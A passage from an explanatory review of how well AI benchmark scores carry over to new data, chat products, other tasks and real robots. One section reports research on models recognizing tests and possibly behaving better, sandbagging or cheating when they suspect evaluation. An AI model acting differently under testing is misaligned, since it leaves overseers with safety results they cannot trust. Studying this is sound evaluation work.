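in percentage points. AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 contest, lost 12.5 points, while the best model lost 10.7. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69, so the advantage of the better models was larger still. This makes overuse an unlikely explanation, though it doesn't rule out a form of overuse that costs every model about the same amount.

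Recht and colleagues blamed small differences in the images, and they had direct evidence that such differences matter. As in the original project, they had paid online workers to pick out the pictures that showed a given class. They then assembled three correctly labeled test sets from the same pool of new photographs. The sets differed only in how often the workers had picked the pictures.

| How the researchers chose the pictures | Average share of workers who picked each picture | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
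|---|---|---|
| To match the original test's popularity | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers picked them | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most popular in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

Choosing different correctly labelled photographs therefore changed the average score by about 14 points. That is about as much as scores varied among nearly all the convolutional networks (the standard design of the period) that came after AlexNet.

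The workers had picked the original ImageNet pictures 71% of the time, so the matched set should have been very slightly easier, but the models did much worse on it. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced this to the small number of workers, about ten, who had judged each picture, which meant that a picture's score depended partly on chance. ImageNet's makers had already removed most of the pictures that workers rarely picked, but nobody had filtered the new pool. A new picture that scored 75% was therefore more likely than an original one with the same score to be a confusing picture whose score was too high by chance.

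Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the size of the problem with a simple model. In one version, if $n$ workers judge each picture, a share $n/(n+4)$ of the new test behaves like the original and the rest behaves like the unfiltered pool. With ten workers, 29% of the test behaves like the unfiltered pool. When 40 workers judged each picture again, they picked the original pictures 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. Correcting for the bias left about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

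So the experiment is weaker evidence that image models are fragile than it first seemed, and better evidence that the rebuilt test was harder. It's also a warning about benchmarks in general, because a careful team tried to reproduce a data source and the remaining differences still changed scores by about eight points. Scores could easily change more for a company whose data nobody has tried to match to a benchmark.

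The models kept almost the same order throughout. Recht and colleagues offer a possible reason, which they present as an illustration and not as the established cause. Suppose each model has a single skill level $s$, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. New images change $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but these are the same for every model, so the model with the higher $s$ stays ahead. The argument breaks down when one number can't describe a model's skill, as with two coding models that are each better at a different kind of task.

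### Larger changes in the data

Models often keep the same accuracy ranking even when the new images differ more from the old ones. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared models on several pairs of datasets, including satellite images and wildlife photographs, and found that accuracy on the familiar data strongly predicted accuracy on the unfamiliar data. This held across model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. The correlation was weaker for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 images and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue images.

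Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the order of models, so that those that do better on familiar data do worse on new data. Roughly, a model may fit mislabelled examples by relying on features unrelated to the task, and those features mislead it once the data change. Models usually keep their order, but a buyer relying on this would still need some reason to think that the data in question are typical.

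Scores can fall much further than they did in the experiment by Recht and colleagues. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, cite a drop of 40 to 45 points on ObjectNet, a test that varies the viewpoint, rotation and background of the objects. Shirali and Hardt, in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, recreated ImageNet by searching the captions of web images without looking at the images, and models trained on ImageNet did much worse on the new dataset. They attribute this to how the images were selected. ImageNet's workers looked at each picture before accepting it, which favoured stereotypical pictures of each class. A caption reveals much less about whether a picture is typical, so the new dataset contained more of the variety found on the web.

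All these experiments tested finished models on new data. Other researchers have retrained models on the new data, which tests the method used to build them. Simon Kornblith, Jonathon Shlens and Quoc Le did this in 2019 with model designs from the ImageNet years. According to Recht and colleagues' summary, better ImageNet models usually did better on other image datasets too, after retraining. When Kornblith and his co-authors trained the designs from scratch, the correlation was still strong, but the ImageNet ranking wasn't fully preserved on some smaller and older datasets.

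ImageNot was a harder test of the same idea. To make it unlike ImageNet, Salaudeen and Hardt excluded every ImageNet class and let software match images to labels without human checking. The two datasets look so different that a network could tell which one an image came from 97% of the time. In the revised version of the study, they trained nine model designs on ImageNot, from AlexNet to recent ones. Because they might hope for a particular ranking, they limited in advance how much they could adjust each design's training settings and gave all nine the same budget.

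All nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracy was lower, at about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but on both datasets the best design was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet. Someone who compared only the scores would have missed that the ranking and the relative improvement carried over.

The two datasets differed more in how well networks trained on them transferred to another task. When Salaudeen and Hardt adapted only the last layer of these networks to CIFAR-10, the ones trained on ImageNet did notably better. Researchers in the 2010s could have used either dataset to decide which design to adopt, but a company that wanted a trained network to build on would have been better off with one trained on ImageNet.

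### The case for rankings

Hardt uses results like these to defend benchmarks in general. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he concedes most of the usual criticisms. According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept test sets locked away, but they put them on the internet and tuned their models to them for years. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because the field progressed anyway. He argues that this was possible because researchers only needed to pick the better of two methods again and again, and a stable ranking was enough for that.

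In the lecture slides *What Benchmarks Really Measure*, Salaudeen makes the defence more precise by distinguishing claims about methods from claims about finished models. A claim that one method is better than another can hold on data very different from the data it was based on. But when the claim is about how good a finished model is at something, the test can be "arbitrarily misleading" unless it resembles the intended use.

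This interpretation seems right, but most of the evidence comes from image classification, where every model did the same task and researchers knew what data it had trained on. Hardt himself doubts that combined rankings of language models are as stable, and adds that the more varied the tasks are, the more sensitive such a ranking is to changes that should be irrelevant.

Hardt's other concern, unequal preparation, can arise without cheating. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) point out that developers increasingly use knowledge of the test tasks when they train a model, even if they never use the test questions.

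Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared how 24 benchmarks ranked 61 models. The rankings often conflicted, even between benchmarks meant to test similar skills. They agreed much better after every model had received the same extra training for each benchmark. This suggests that the models differ in some fairly general way that ordinary testing obscures. But Zhang and colleagues accept that testing a model without the extra training is still useful for judging whether it is ready to deploy.

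### Language-model tests in new words

Researchers can't rebuild a language-model test the way Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet if nobody knows what text the models were trained on. An easier experiment is to reword the questions. If a model has learned the answers together with the original wording, its score should fall.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes a large experiment of this kind with 34 models. Accuracy varied with the wording of the questions, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. On older benchmarks, more models tended to do better with the original wording, as expected if the questions had leaked into training data. The trend wasn't statistically significant, and the paper offers leakage as a conjecture.

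Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, made a smaller but more detailed comparison. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, in two ways. One version used different words, and the other replaced the main names in the question with indirect descriptions. The table gives the percentage of questions that each of six models got right.

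| Model | Original | Different words | Indirect descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3 | 69.8 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1 | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o | 58.8 | 67.7 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9 | 46.9 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 33.3 | 26.0 |

The average score fell by 5.1 points with different words and by 7 points with indirect descriptions. The indirect versions didn't change the models' ranking, but with different words GPT-4o rose from fourth place to second, and Qwen's lead over it shrank from 24.5 points to 2.1.

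Reddy M and Karmakar see the drops as a sign that models rely on familiar wording. That may be right, but the experiment is too small and too loosely controlled to show it. With 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 9 points. The model also has to work out what an indirect description refers to, so the new question may simply be harder. GPT-4o may have gained on the reworded questions because it wrote them. DeepSeek-R1's 29% is so low for a model built to reason that the scoring may have missed some of its answers.

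Rewording also leaves the underlying question the same. In a stricter experiment that Reddy M and Karmakar mention, other researchers rebuilt MMLU while trying to exclude anything models might have seen, and both the scores and the ranking changed. When a ranking changes, *SSP-Bench* (2026), a system for generating fresh safety and privacy tests, suggests looking at where the change occurs. The old test was probably badly designed if the change is confined to one of several abilities it mixed together, but if the change is spread evenly over all of them, particular models probably have real weaknesses that the old questions missed.

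### Why close scores change places

Even in the ImageNet experiment, the order of the top models changed somewhat. The model that ranked first on the original test, with 82.9%, came third on the new one, and the model that ranked fourth, with 82.5%, came first. The 0.4-point lead was too small to carry over to the new images, where both models scored 72.2% to one decimal place.

A little arithmetic shows why this should be expected. Suppose a model's score in any setting is its general ability plus a deviation of its own, which may come from luck or from something about the setting that suits that model. If abilities vary across models with standard deviation $a$, and deviations with standard deviation $d$, the correlation between scores in two settings is

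$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+d^2}$$

If the deviations are 2 points and the models' abilities are spread widely, with $a=15$, the correlation is 0.98 and the ranking will hardly change. If the deviations are the same size but the models are bunched together, with $a=1$, the correlation is 0.2 and the ranking in one setting is a poor predictor of the ranking in the other. A change of setting that leaves one leaderboard intact can therefore reorder another.

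Scores bunch together most when a test has become too easy. For example, two of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on an older materials test, but they were 18.7 points apart on *FrontierMat* (2026), a harder benchmark of research problems in materials science. A buyer who saw only the older scores would have had no reason to prefer either model.

The models' ranking was also more stable on the harder test. When FrontierMat's makers randomly resampled its problems 10,000 times, GPT-6 Astra ranked first among five general-purpose models in 97% of the samples. But resampling from the same collection only measures the effect of chance in choosing its problems.

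### The same questions through an API and a chat product

Benchmark scores usually come from testing a model through its API (application programming interface), which lets software send it requests. Most people instead use a chat product such as ChatGPT, where the developer adds hidden instructions and extra software around the model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tests whether API scores carry over to these products.

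They compared seven systems: two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. Six of their nine benchmarks test general knowledge and reasoning, and to save time they used only 858 of the original 28,659 questions from these. The other three were BBQ, which tests for social bias, AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge, and a test of flattery. In the flattery test, a model reads a personal story and a version that reverses who was in the wrong, and it loses marks for siding with the writer both times.

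Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues sent each question, in identical words, five times to the API and five times to the chat product. They started a new chat for every question, switched off memory and personalization, and sent matching requests within seconds of each other in case a developer updated the model in between. They also switched off tools such as web search, except in Gemini, where they could only ask the model not to search. The same software marked both sets of answers. People checked 1,280 of its decisions and agreed with 98.7% of them.

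Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chat product, with a 95% margin of about 2.2 points either way. All seven systems did better through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. Results were also more consistent through the API, where two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% in the chat product.

The gaps varied widely around these averages. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points higher through the API on the flattery test, and GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points higher on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to. The chat product did better in some other combinations of system and benchmark. GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 differed by an average of 4.5 points through the API, regardless of which scored higher. GPT 5.4's gap between the API and the chat product was about as large.

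The average rank correlation between the API and chat product results was 0.52, so the API ranking was only a rough guide to the ranking of the chat products. As expected from the arithmetic about bunched scores, the rankings agreed less when the scores were close together. The correlation was 0.11 on MMLU, where all the scores lay between about 92% and 96%, and 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where they ranged from about 12% to 63%.

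These correlations are very uncertain because they come from only seven systems, and the contrast between them is more informative than either number. If the seven were a random sample, a conventional 95% interval would run from about −0.7 to 0.8 for the MMLU correlation and from about 0.75 to 0.99 for the AA-Omniscience one.

Some reversals involved systems from the same company:

| Benchmark | System | Through the API | In the chat product |
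|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| BBQ | GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| WinoGrande | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 88.3% |
| WinoGrande | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3% | 89.0% |

Sonnet led the cheaper Haiku by 5 points on WinoGrande, but someone who chose Sonnet for that reason would have found no lead in the chat product.

Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the chat product. They first added publicly circulating copies of the hidden instructions that the products are thought to use. This made the API about as inconsistent as the chat product but hardly affected accuracy. Across the five systems with such instructions available, the average size of the accuracy gap between the API and the chat product, ignoring its direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4.

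They also varied how much randomness the API allowed in the answers and how long the models could reason, using four models and two benchmarks. The randomness settings made no significant difference to accuracy. Reasoning time made a difference only for one model on one benchmark, where accuracy changed by 2.2 points. Outside researchers therefore can't reproduce a chat product by adjusting the API settings tried here.

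The study's main weakness is that nobody outside the companies could confirm that the API and the chat product were running the same version of a model. Wang and colleagues matched them by name and documentation. If a company quietly serves a cheaper version in its chat product, part of the gap comes from the different model rather than the software around it. This is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to know the cause of the gap, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to rely on a published score, because in either case the score describes something other than the product.

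The gap also matters only to buyers who use the chat product, such as a law firm that buys subscriptions for its staff. A company that builds its own software on the API gets the model that the benchmark tested, at least until it adds its own instructions and tools.

### When a model recognizes a test

People sometimes behave differently because they know that someone is studying them, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. Language models can show something similar. A model that recognizes a safety test might behave better than in ordinary use, or it might behave worse because it concludes that a simulation has no real consequences. In a test of ability, it might deliberately do badly or look for a way to cheat.

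A simple calculation shows when this would bias a test. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and otherwise misbehaves at some fixed rate. Let $r_t$ be the share of test cases in which it suspects a test and $r_u$ the share of real cases in which it does. Then

$$\frac{\text{misbehaviour rate in the test}}{\text{misbehaviour rate in real use}}=\frac{1-r_t}{1-r_u}$$

If the model suspects a test in 80% of test cases and 10% of real ones, the test will show less than a quarter of the true rate. The test will be accurate if the model is equally suspicious in both settings, at any level of suspicion, or if suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour. An evaluator therefore needs to know how much more often the model suspects a test during testing than in real use, and how suspicion changes its behaviour.

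Most measurements so far show only whether models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families outscored the older ones.

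These figures are best treated as an upper limit on how often the models notice a test unprompted, since they measure what the models can do when asked. A model is unlikely to recognize a test during a task if it can't do so when asked, and even if it can, it might not do so unprompted. The limit assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

A model's answers about whether it is being tested also depend heavily on the question. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 records from a small version of SWE-bench. It answered "test" at most 5% of the time when asked about the motive behind an exchange, but more than 89% of the time when asked where the exchange had come from. A model can therefore classify a realistic programming task as real work even when it can identify the task as coming from a benchmark.

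A model's style also affects how real a test looks. In Li and colleagues' comparison, all the models judged records produced by Claude models to be more like real use than records from GPT or Gemini models, whatever the task. The difference remained when another model rewrote up to nine of the last messages. This is a problem for methods like OpenAI's simulations of deployment, because the older model's style in the earlier messages may still affect how real the test looks.

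Another approach is to count how often models mention, without being asked, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs. Anthropic found that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% while it was training Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Those counts need a comparison with real use, since a model may also suspect a test when there is none. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam mentioned being tested about as often in the developer's safety tests as in real traffic, except in one test of attempts to get around its safeguards. This suggests that $r_t$ and $r_u$ are close. But the report warns that a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so the comparison is reassuring only if unspoken suspicion is also about as common in tests as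 in real use.

The UK AI Security Institute has a design that could show what leads a model to flag a task as a possible test. In its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), it collected real coding sessions in which its staff had used Claude, then ran summaries of the same tasks through its testing software. If a model flags the staff's tasks as possible tests only when they run in the testing software, the software is the clue. If it rarely flags those tasks in either setting but does flag the institute's safety scenarios, the clue is in the scenarios.

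Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it says. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from real ones in all six models examined, scoring above 0.7 on the same scale as before. The models' internal activity therefore differs between the two kinds of prompt, but the result doesn't show that the models use this difference.

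Some experiments change the model's internal activity. Li and colleagues cite several, including work by Anthropic, in which strengthening or suppressing the signals connected with test recognition changed behaviour that matters for safety. This is the best evidence that recognition can cause a change in behaviour, because everything else about the test stays the same. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 openly available models, also manipulates these signals, and it treats recognizing a test and acting differently because of it as separate questions. A high recognition score alone therefore doesn't mean that a safety result is wrong. Experiments on a model's internals also don't show how often an unaltered model would act on a suspicion that it is being tested, which Li and colleagues list as an open problem.

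### Users, consequences and combined changes

None of these experiments involved people using the system for their own purposes. Wang and colleagues sent one question per chat and recorded the answer. A real user might have asked a vaguer question, noticed that the answer looked odd and asked again, or believed a wrong answer that sounded confident, and any of these could matter more than a difference of 3.4 points.

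The scores also weight all mistakes equally, however serious they are. On ImageNet, confusing two breeds of terrier counts the same as confusing a terrier with a truck. A system that loses one point on a new dataset through errors that would be disastrous in use could therefore be worse than one that loses several points through trivial errors.

Changing one condition at a time lets researchers identify what caused a difference in scores, but a company that adopts a model changes many conditions together, and the combined effect may not equal the sum of the separate ones. Suppose a model scores 10 points lower on private code and 3 points lower when used through a chat product. If the chat product causes failures only on tasks that private code already made too hard, the total loss could be just 10 points. If unfamiliar code makes the model depend more on settings that the chat product changes,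 the loss could be well over 13 points. Testing every combination of five such changes would take 32 experiments.

The controls can even remove the features that matter most to users. Wang and colleagues switched off web search and memory to make the comparison fair, but customers usually leave them on. Search could easily make up for the 3.4 points on factual questions, and memory could make answers better or worse depending on what the user had said in earlier conversations.

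## Studies that correlate benchmark scores with results elsewhere

Researchers can test whether a benchmark predicts another outcome by scoring several systems on the benchmark, measuring the same systems separately on that outcome, and comparing the results. The better the scores predict the outcome, the higher the benchmark's predictive validity for it.

Benchmark makers seldom check whether scores correlate with results elsewhere. Even simpler checks are uncommon. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for *Measuring What Matters* (2025) and found that only about 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare models, which is much easier. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Amelia Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks at work or decided not to. Academics mostly thought benchmarks were good enough for tracking research progress,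 but people working on products and policy often found them inadequate for real decisions.

### The confound of general ability

Stronger models tend to do better at almost everything, so nearly any two tests will correlate across a wide range of models. Suppose scores on a trivia quiz correlate at 0.72 with the share of bug reports that models fix. If general ability correlates at 0.9 with the quiz and 0.8 with bug fixing, the *partial correlation*, which removes the influence of general ability, is

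$$\frac{0.72-0.9\times 0.8}{\sqrt{(1-0.9^2)(1-0.8^2)}}=0$$

The quiz would still help a company choose between a strong model and a weak one, but not between two models of similar general ability. A developer could also raise a model's quiz score by training it on trivia, without making it any better at fixing bugs.

Partial correlations can also remove too much. If skill at finding errors is part of general ability, controlling for general ability removes some of the skill the benchmark was supposed to measure. It therefore helps to also check how well benchmark scores predict results elsewhere.

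### Commonsense tests

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 openly available models from six families on four well-known commonsense benchmarks, including WinoGrande and HellaSwag (which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene). They compared the models' scores with their results on eight other language tasks that require unstated background knowledge, such as working out what a character wrongly believes or recognizing sarcasm. The controls were a grammar test, a mathematics and logic test, and a science test.

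The raw correlations were strong for only a few tasks, mainly False Beliefs and TRIP, which tests whether a model can tell if a sequence of physical events makes sense. Some correlations with a test of implied meaning were negative. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by an average of six places, so choosing by benchmark score would often have led to the wrong model.

After Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and the control tests, no correlation remained statistically significant when corrected for the number of comparisons. This is only weak evidence that the benchmarks add nothing beyond those controls, because 23 models leave little variation after so many controls. Some of the estimated correlations were still large, including the one between HellaSwag and TRIP.

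The prediction test was more favourable to the benchmarks. Gevers and Daelemans fitted a regression to five of the families, predicted the results of the sixth, and repeated this for each family. They measured success with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. With only model size and the control tests as predictors, $R^2$ was about −0.28 for accuracy on False Beliefs and 0.04 on TRIP. Adding the commonsense scores raised these figures to 0.48 and 0.45. The gains on other tasks were smaller or depended on the metric, and predictions for sarcasm and a test of emotions in conversation were worse than guessing the average.

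The benchmarks seem to contain some information beyond general ability, but only about certain tasks, and their names don't reliably indicate which ones. On average, benchmark scores correlated less with performance on tasks from the same area, such as social reasoning, than with performance on tasks from other areas.

Four of the benchmarks also had revised versions, with bad questions removed or reworded. Most revisions ranked the models much as the originals did, and none was reliably better at predicting the outcomes. The revised WinoGrande correlated with False Beliefs at only 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original.

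Some benchmarks may have failed to predict outcomes because the outcomes were measured imprecisely. The emotion test had only 31 items, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points, and no benchmark can predict that random variation. The models were also small or old by current standards, and nobody knows whether the same pattern holds for today's strongest models.

### Labels and scoring methods

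Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for similar patterns on a larger scale, with 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, then compared how they ranked the models. Rankings on "reasoning" tests agreed with rankings on "knowledge" tests about as well as with rankings on other reasoning tests. Safety tests often ranked models differently even when they shared a label, such as "bias" or "refusal". This may be because a word like "bias" covers several different things, rather than because the tests are bad.

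The accuracy score on BBQ, a bias test, seems to measure something other than bias, since it agreed better with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. In one BBQ question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model that answers "John" may be biased or just bad at reasoning. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

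Sharing a scoring format, such as multiple choice, also predicted agreement between two benchmarks, about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did. When Desai and colleagues distinguished only between tests marked by a language model and all other tests, sharing a concept no longer predicted agreement. This is a further problem for studies of predictive validity. If a language model marks both the benchmark and the outcome, the two may correlate because some models write in a style that the marker scores highly.

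Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for general ability, which could explain much of the agreement among the capability tests. But refusal tests and tests of excessive refusal rank models in nearly opposite orders. General ability can't easily explain that, so at least those two kinds of test measure different things.

### A competition with hidden tasks

Another way to control for general ability is to hold the model constant. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition to build AI agents for maintaining industrial equipment. Every entry ran on the same language model, Llama-3-70B, and teams could change only the instructions for planning a job or the software that carried out the plan. Teams competed on 11 public scenarios, and the organizers then ran each team's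 best entry on 11 hidden scenarios involving other types of equipment.

For planning, the public and hidden scores of 20 teams had a rank correlation of 0.69. For execution, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams. The team with the highest public execution score fell from 72.7% to a hidden score of 45.5%, while two teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%.

The data are too weak to support Patel and colleagues' conclusion that the public execution scores gave no information about hidden performance. The leader's drop amounts to three scenarios out of 11, and on a test that short, the score of an agent that succeeds 55% of the time has a standard error of 15 points. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, so a moderate positive relation is quite possible.

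The average planning score also fell by 11.3 points on the hidden scenarios. Harder scenarios may explain some of the drop, but the organizers had picked each team's best public result from as many as 50 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores usually overstates how well a system performs.

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, use this competition to argue for a different kind of ranking. They want leaderboards to favour agents whose rank holds up on new tasks, and propose three tests of this. The mildest uses held-out scenarios from the same benchmark. A harder one ranks agents on five of a benchmark's six groups of scenarios, such as those about chillers or hydraulic pumps, and checks the ranking on the sixth. In the hardest, the organizers reword requests, rename machines, shift dates or add irrelevant details. An agent's score would then be

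$$PV=\alpha\bar Y-\beta\sigma_{\text{rank}}-\gamma\,\mathrm{IQR}(Y)$$

where $\bar Y$ is its average result, $\sigma_{\text{rank}}$ is how much its rank varies across the tests, $\mathrm{IQR}(Y)$ is the spread of its results across scenarios, and the weights are still to be chosen.

The tests seem worthwhile. In one study the proposal cites, an agent's success rate fell from 84% on bearings to 43% on motors, and vaguer requests, like those operators make, cut it from 81% to 49%. But the name "predictive validity" is confusing here, because the formula measures a single agent's average result, with penalties for inconsistency, rather than a correlation between two rankings, which can only be calculated across a set of agents.

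The proposal also sets conditions under which Patel and colleagues would accept that they were wrong, but one of them is too easy to satisfy. It counts a rank correlation below 0.85 on two of the three tests as support for their position. With tests of 11 scenarios and agents that succeed about half the time on average, chance alone would typically push the correlation below 0.85 unless the agents' true success rates had a standard deviation of at least about 29 percentage points. The study, which they have not yet run, would need far longer tests to distinguish unstable agents from noisy scores.

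### Forecasts and money raised

In all the studies described so far, the outcome was another test. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) used an outcome that nobody in AI had designed: the amount of money raised by 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The researchers asked 19 language models which project in each pair would raise more, and registered the predictions before the campaigns closed. The projects raised between $10 and about $482,000.

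Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rank correlation between its predicted order and the real one, at 0.74. The best of three investors with MBA training reached 0.45, and the pooled judgments of 346 managers reached 0.19. Anthropic's Claude models ranked near the bottom of the language models despite being among the strongest on common benchmarks.

Csaszar and colleagues then checked which of three benchmarks predicted forecasting accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, accounted for 32% of the variation between models. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, accounted for 9%, and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, for 4%. Only the relation with Humanity's Last Exam was statistically significant. A model that scored one standard deviation higher on that test had a forecasting correlation 0.08 higher, or 0.15 in a regression that included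 all three benchmarks.

The larger coefficient in the combined regression is some evidence against the general-ability explanation, because the other two benchmarks partly control for general ability. Csaszar and colleagues go further and suggest that being a "deep thinker" drives foresight, but 19 models are too few to support that claim. Taken separately, the estimates for Humanity's Last Exam and LiveCodeBench are too imprecise to show that one predicts better than the other.

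In a repeat of the tournament with 26 new projects, the models' accuracy rankings correlated at only about 0.54 with those from the first tournament. The benchmark's $R^2$ of 32% corresponds to a correlation of 0.57, so it predicted the first tournament's results about as well as the second tournament did. A buyer could hardly expect more from a benchmark, but the low correlation between the two tournaments also suggests that the outcome was noisy.

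### Robots in simulation and in the room

Robotics researchers have done the most work on this question. They test *policies*, the models that control robots, in simulation because real trials are slow, so they need to know whether the policy that performs best in simulation also performs best on a real robot.

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, scanned a laboratory room containing cardboard obstacles and built a copy of it in the simulator Habitat. They ran nine navigation models over the same routes in both places, with 405 runs in the real room. Under the settings of a 2019 simulation contest, simulated and real success rates had a Pearson correlation ($r$, which measures how closely points follow a straight line) of 0.18. Nearly every model succeeded almost all the time in the simulator, while real success rates varied widely.

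Much of the problem came from collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, while the real robot stopped, and the models had learned to use the sliding to take shortcuts. After Kadian and colleagues turned off sliding and tuned the level of simulated movement error, the correlation rose to 0.84. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because they chose these settings using the same nine models. But there was a good independent reason to remove the sliding, and simulated scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

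Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, and a new way to measure agreement. Pearson's correlation can change a lot because of tiny differences between similar policies, and a rank correlation treats every swap of neighbours alike. Their *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) counts how much each mistake would cost:

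$$\mathrm{MMRV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\,|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{simulator misorders } i \text{ and } j]$$

Here $R_i$ is policy $i$'s real success rate, and the last factor is 1 for a misordered pair and 0 otherwise. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 80%, 75% and 20%. A simulator that ranks them correctly except for swapping the top two has an MMRV of 0.03, and one that swaps the bottom two has an MMRV of 0.37, although the rank correlation is 0.5 in both cases. The second mistake could lead someone to choose a policy that usually fails.

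In SIMPLER's simulations, a policy called Octo-Base was unusually sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm. Li and colleagues tested this prediction by wrapping the real arm in gift paper, and found that Octo-Base was more sensitive to the change than a rival policy.

Later simulators look more realistic. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns short videos of real rooms into simulated ones. Others replace the physics engine with a *world model*, a neural network that generates video of what would happen next. *RoboWorld* (2026) does this and compares its results with *RoboArena* (2025), a ranking based on real trials at many sites. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) presents another world model. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) retests three existing simulators on the same tasks.

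| Study | Systems compared | Pearson correlation with real robots |
|---|---|---|
| Kadian and colleagues | 9 navigation models | 0.18, then 0.84 after changes |
| Li and colleagues (SIMPLER) | 6 policies | 0.92 |
| Jain and colleagues | 4 policies | 0.90 |
| *A Practical Recipe* | 5 policies | SIMPLER 0.40; VLA-Arena 0.73; REALM 0.79 |
| *RoboWorld* | 8 policies | 0.99 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies | 0.98 |

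The retest is the most useful of these for a buyer, because the researchers who ran it were not validating their own simulator. In the retest, SIMPLER's correlation was less than half of what its developers had reported, though the policies and tasks were different. A simulator's record with earlier policies may not apply to new ones. *AutoEval* (2025) had already found one policy that did very poorly in SIMPLER at putting a toy eggplant in a sink but usually succeeded on the real robot.

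Agreement in the retest also varied widely around the average. VLA-Arena's ranking of the five policies matched the real-robot ranking exactly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but the rank correlation was zero when they changed the lighting or blurred the images. In both the retest and PolaRiS, a little extra training on simulated scenes made policies' simulated results match their real results better, but too much made the match worse.

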